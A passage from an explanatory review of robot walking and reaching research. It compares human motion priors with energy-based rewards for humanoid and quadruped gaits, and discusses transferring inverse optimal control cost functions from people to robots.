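|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | 0.564 | 0.02% | 0.581 |
| With slope aid | 0.543 | 0.07% | 0.555 |
| With human motion prior | 0.498 | 16% | 0.521 |
| With both | 0.459 | 4.6% | 0.436 |

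In simulation, the human motion prior reduced the cost by about 12%, although its reward contains no measure of effort. The human recordings therefore gave the robot some useful information about economical walking, but the prior also made the robot slower to reach the required speed and more likely to get stuck.

The slope aid reduced the cost further, so copying human walking didn't by itself give the robot its most economical gait. The prior may have looked good partly because the basic reward discouraged effort so little.

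The robots that used human recordings walked more upright than the others, which kept their knees more bent. This cost of transport leaves out motor heat, so it may understate the benefit of the upright posture. Measuring battery power would show whether it does.

The two policies with the human prior were hard to tell apart by eye, but the one trained with the slope aid had a 16% lower cost on the physical robot. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers tested only one policy of each kind, in two to six short walks per direction. If the difference is real, even someone who knew the robot's exact design could not have reliably judged its economy by watching it walk.

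The engineers gave both robots the same final reward, but learning led them to different gaits, one more economical than the other. Someone who used inverse optimal control and assumed that both robots moved optimally would wrongly infer a higher effort weight for the more economical one. People who learn a skill in different ways could mislead an observer in the same way.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues reduced the energy a robot uses to walk without relying on recordings of human motion. In tests on the physical BRUCE robot at about 0.12 metres per second, ECO, their policy with an energy limit, used 1.75 watts on average. This compared with 3.91 watts for a policy with an ordinary energy penalty and 9.12 watts for a controller that repeatedly planned a short way ahead with a mechanical model. The robot stood taller under the controllers that used less energy, and under ECO it also bent its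 knees less and needed less knee torque.

These figures come from torque and joint speed, so they leave out heat, as does the G1's cost of transport. But they show that a limit on mechanical work can straighten a walking robot's knees, because the motor in a bent knee does work when the knee moves under load. The limit would not affect a robot standing still.

ECO's gait depended on more than energy. The reward specified step timing, body height and how far to lift the feet, and a separate constraint made the left and right legs move alike. Without that constraint, the robot walked unnaturally.

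The heel-to-toe roll seen in humans didn't appear. The researchers suggest that it would take extra control effort on BRUCE and require the robot to lift its feet higher.

*The Duke Humanoid* (2024) is further evidence that a robot can save energy without imitating human motion. Its designers built the robot to stand easily with straight knees and trained a policy to let its legs swing passively where possible. This reduced the cost of transport by up to 50% in simulation and 31% on the physical robot.

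Fu and colleagues make the strongest claim that natural gaits can come from saving energy. They rewarded a 12-kilogram four-legged robot for moving at a set speed, staying upright and using little energy. They gave it no recorded motion to copy and no prescribed order of steps. It learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, to trot at 0.9 and to bounce, with all four feet briefly off the ground, at 1.5.

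They compared these speeds with those at which animals change gait, using the Froude number

v²/(gh)

where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the hip. Animals of different sizes but similar shape tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values were 0.059 for walking, 0.316 for trotting and 1.110 for bouncing, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 of sheep.

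The learned gaits also used less energy than preprogrammed versions. In simulation, the learned walk used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for the preprogrammed walk. The difference was much smaller for bouncing, where the learned gait used 90.7 compared with 93.9. The preprogrammed controller did not optimise the path of the swinging feet for energy, so it was a fairly easy baseline to beat.

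However, minimising energy was not enough to produce natural gaits, which also depended on the terrain, the speed targets and the training method. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground instead of slightly uneven terrain, all ten attempts produced unnatural, unstable gaits. When they trained a single policy for all speeds from scratch, it learned only to walk and trot, although trotting is inefficient at high speed. They had to train three separate policies first and use these to teach the combined one.

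None of these studies compares a faithful copy of a person's walk with the most energy-efficient gait the same humanoid could learn. Across these studies, though, humanoids benefit from straighter knees, whether the posture comes from human recordings or from reducing energy use.

### Transferring the cost instead of the motion

An alternative is to infer a person's cost function and have the robot find the movement that minimizes it. The robot can then adapt to its own masses and motors and plan movements the person never demonstrated.

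In 2010, Katja Mombaur, Anh Truong and Jean-Paul Laumond recorded the routes people walked to reach a given position facing a given direction. They fitted a cost to these routes, with terms for travel time, forward, sideways and turning acceleration, and the angle between the body and the goal. They then used the fitted cost to plan routes for HRP-2, a humanoid robot whose own controller computed the steps.

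This cost could transfer because all its terms describe the path of the body through space, so it is a practical example of the argument for state-only rewards. It could not be used to determine how heavily the robot should penalize torque at its knees. Rebula and colleagues describe a later study that used a simple mechanical model to transfer human walking on stepping stones to a robot. They also note that engineers still usually tune the costs in humanoid controllers by hand.

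Cost terms that depend on torque are harder to transfer. Mass times height is about 35 times as large for a 70-kilogram person 1.7 metres tall as it is for BRUCE. If the two bodies had the same shape, the person would need about 35 times as much torque to hold the same posture, and squared torque would be about 1,250 times as large. A cost on joint acceleration would be the same for both if they made the same joint movements.

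Suppose a researcher fits a mixture of squared torque and joint acceleration to the person and gives the robot the same weights. The torque term then matters 1,250 times less relative to the acceleration term, and the robot moves almost as if effort didn't matter. Dividing each torque by body weight times height would correct for size. Dividing by the strength of each joint would give a different mixture, and neither correction would account for gearboxes or heat.

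| Term in the human cost | Meaning on a robot |
|---|---|
| Time, distance to the target, smoothness of the hand's path | Unchanged |
| Smoothness of joint angles | Unchanged if the joints correspond |
| Mechanical work | Still measured in joules, but leaves out motor heat and may count recoverable braking energy |
| Squared torque | Related to motor heat, after adjustment for each joint's motor and gears |
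| Muscle activation, metabolic energy, co-contraction | No direct counterpart in a robot with one motor per joint |
| Joint pain or discomfort | Needs a replacement, such as a limit on wear or impact |

Even the unchanged terms need the right weights. A person may accept a slower reach to save energy, but a robot plugged into a power supply may have no reason to. Rebula and colleagues also cite an experiment on pointing movements in which fitted costs did not carry over from one condition to another. If a cost doesn't predict the same person's behaviour in a new condition, there is little reason to trust it for a robot with a different body.

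A subtler problem is that the inferred cost can depend on which arm is modelled. In *Inverse Optimal Control for robot arm motions*, Hoogerwerf (2018) recorded human reaches with two depth cameras, then used the bilevel method to find the mixture of smoothness, energy and time costs that best reproduced them. He did this with a model of the human arm and again with a model of one arm of YuMi, an industrial robot with seven joints in each arm. The same recordings produced different cost weights for the two models.

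Hoogerwerf used the cost fitted with the robot model to plan YuMi's movements. This makes sense if the aim is for the robot to move like a human, because those weights made the robot's optimal movement resemble the recordings as closely as possible. But the weights don't describe how much the person minded effort, because they partly compensate for differences between the human and robot arms, much as fitted weights can compensate for a wrong body mass. They mainly let the robot imitate human reaches to new targets.

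### Human-like motion as a goal

Moving like a human may be worth some extra energy when a robot works near people. Hoogerwerf argues that people have long practice interpreting one another's movements, so a robot that moves like a person may be easier to understand and predict. A robot arm that takes an unfamiliar path to save a little energy could startle the person beside it.

Hoogerwerf, Bharatheesha and Clever tested part of this argument in *IOC Based Trajectory Generation to Increase Human Acceptance of Robot Motions* (2021). Participants compared YuMi's new movements with two standard kinds, one that changes each joint angle evenly and one that moves the hand in a straight line. Participants found the new movements more human-like and felt at least as comfortable and safe with them.

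This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers describe the experiment as small and the observations as preliminary, and people can feel safe without being safe. A stronger test would measure how soon people can tell which object the arm is reaching for and how often they have to move out of its way. It would also measure the arm's energy use, so engineers could decide whether any benefit justifies it.

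Another reason to accept extra effort is to make a robot's motion expressive. *Beyond Kinematic Tracking* aims to preserve the character of a performance, so its "energy" term penalises the robot for moving either more or less vigorously than the recorded performer. In a dance or an enthusiastic wave, minimising effort would remove part of what the engineers want to copy.

Engineers can also let the priority change with the robot's condition. Olaf's policy follows the animation closely while its motors are cool. As a motor approaches its temperature limit, the policy reduces torque and lets the movement drift slightly from the animation. Besides protecting the hardware, this can prevent falls like the racing humanoid's, which can happen when a robot copies a movement faithfully until its motors cut out.
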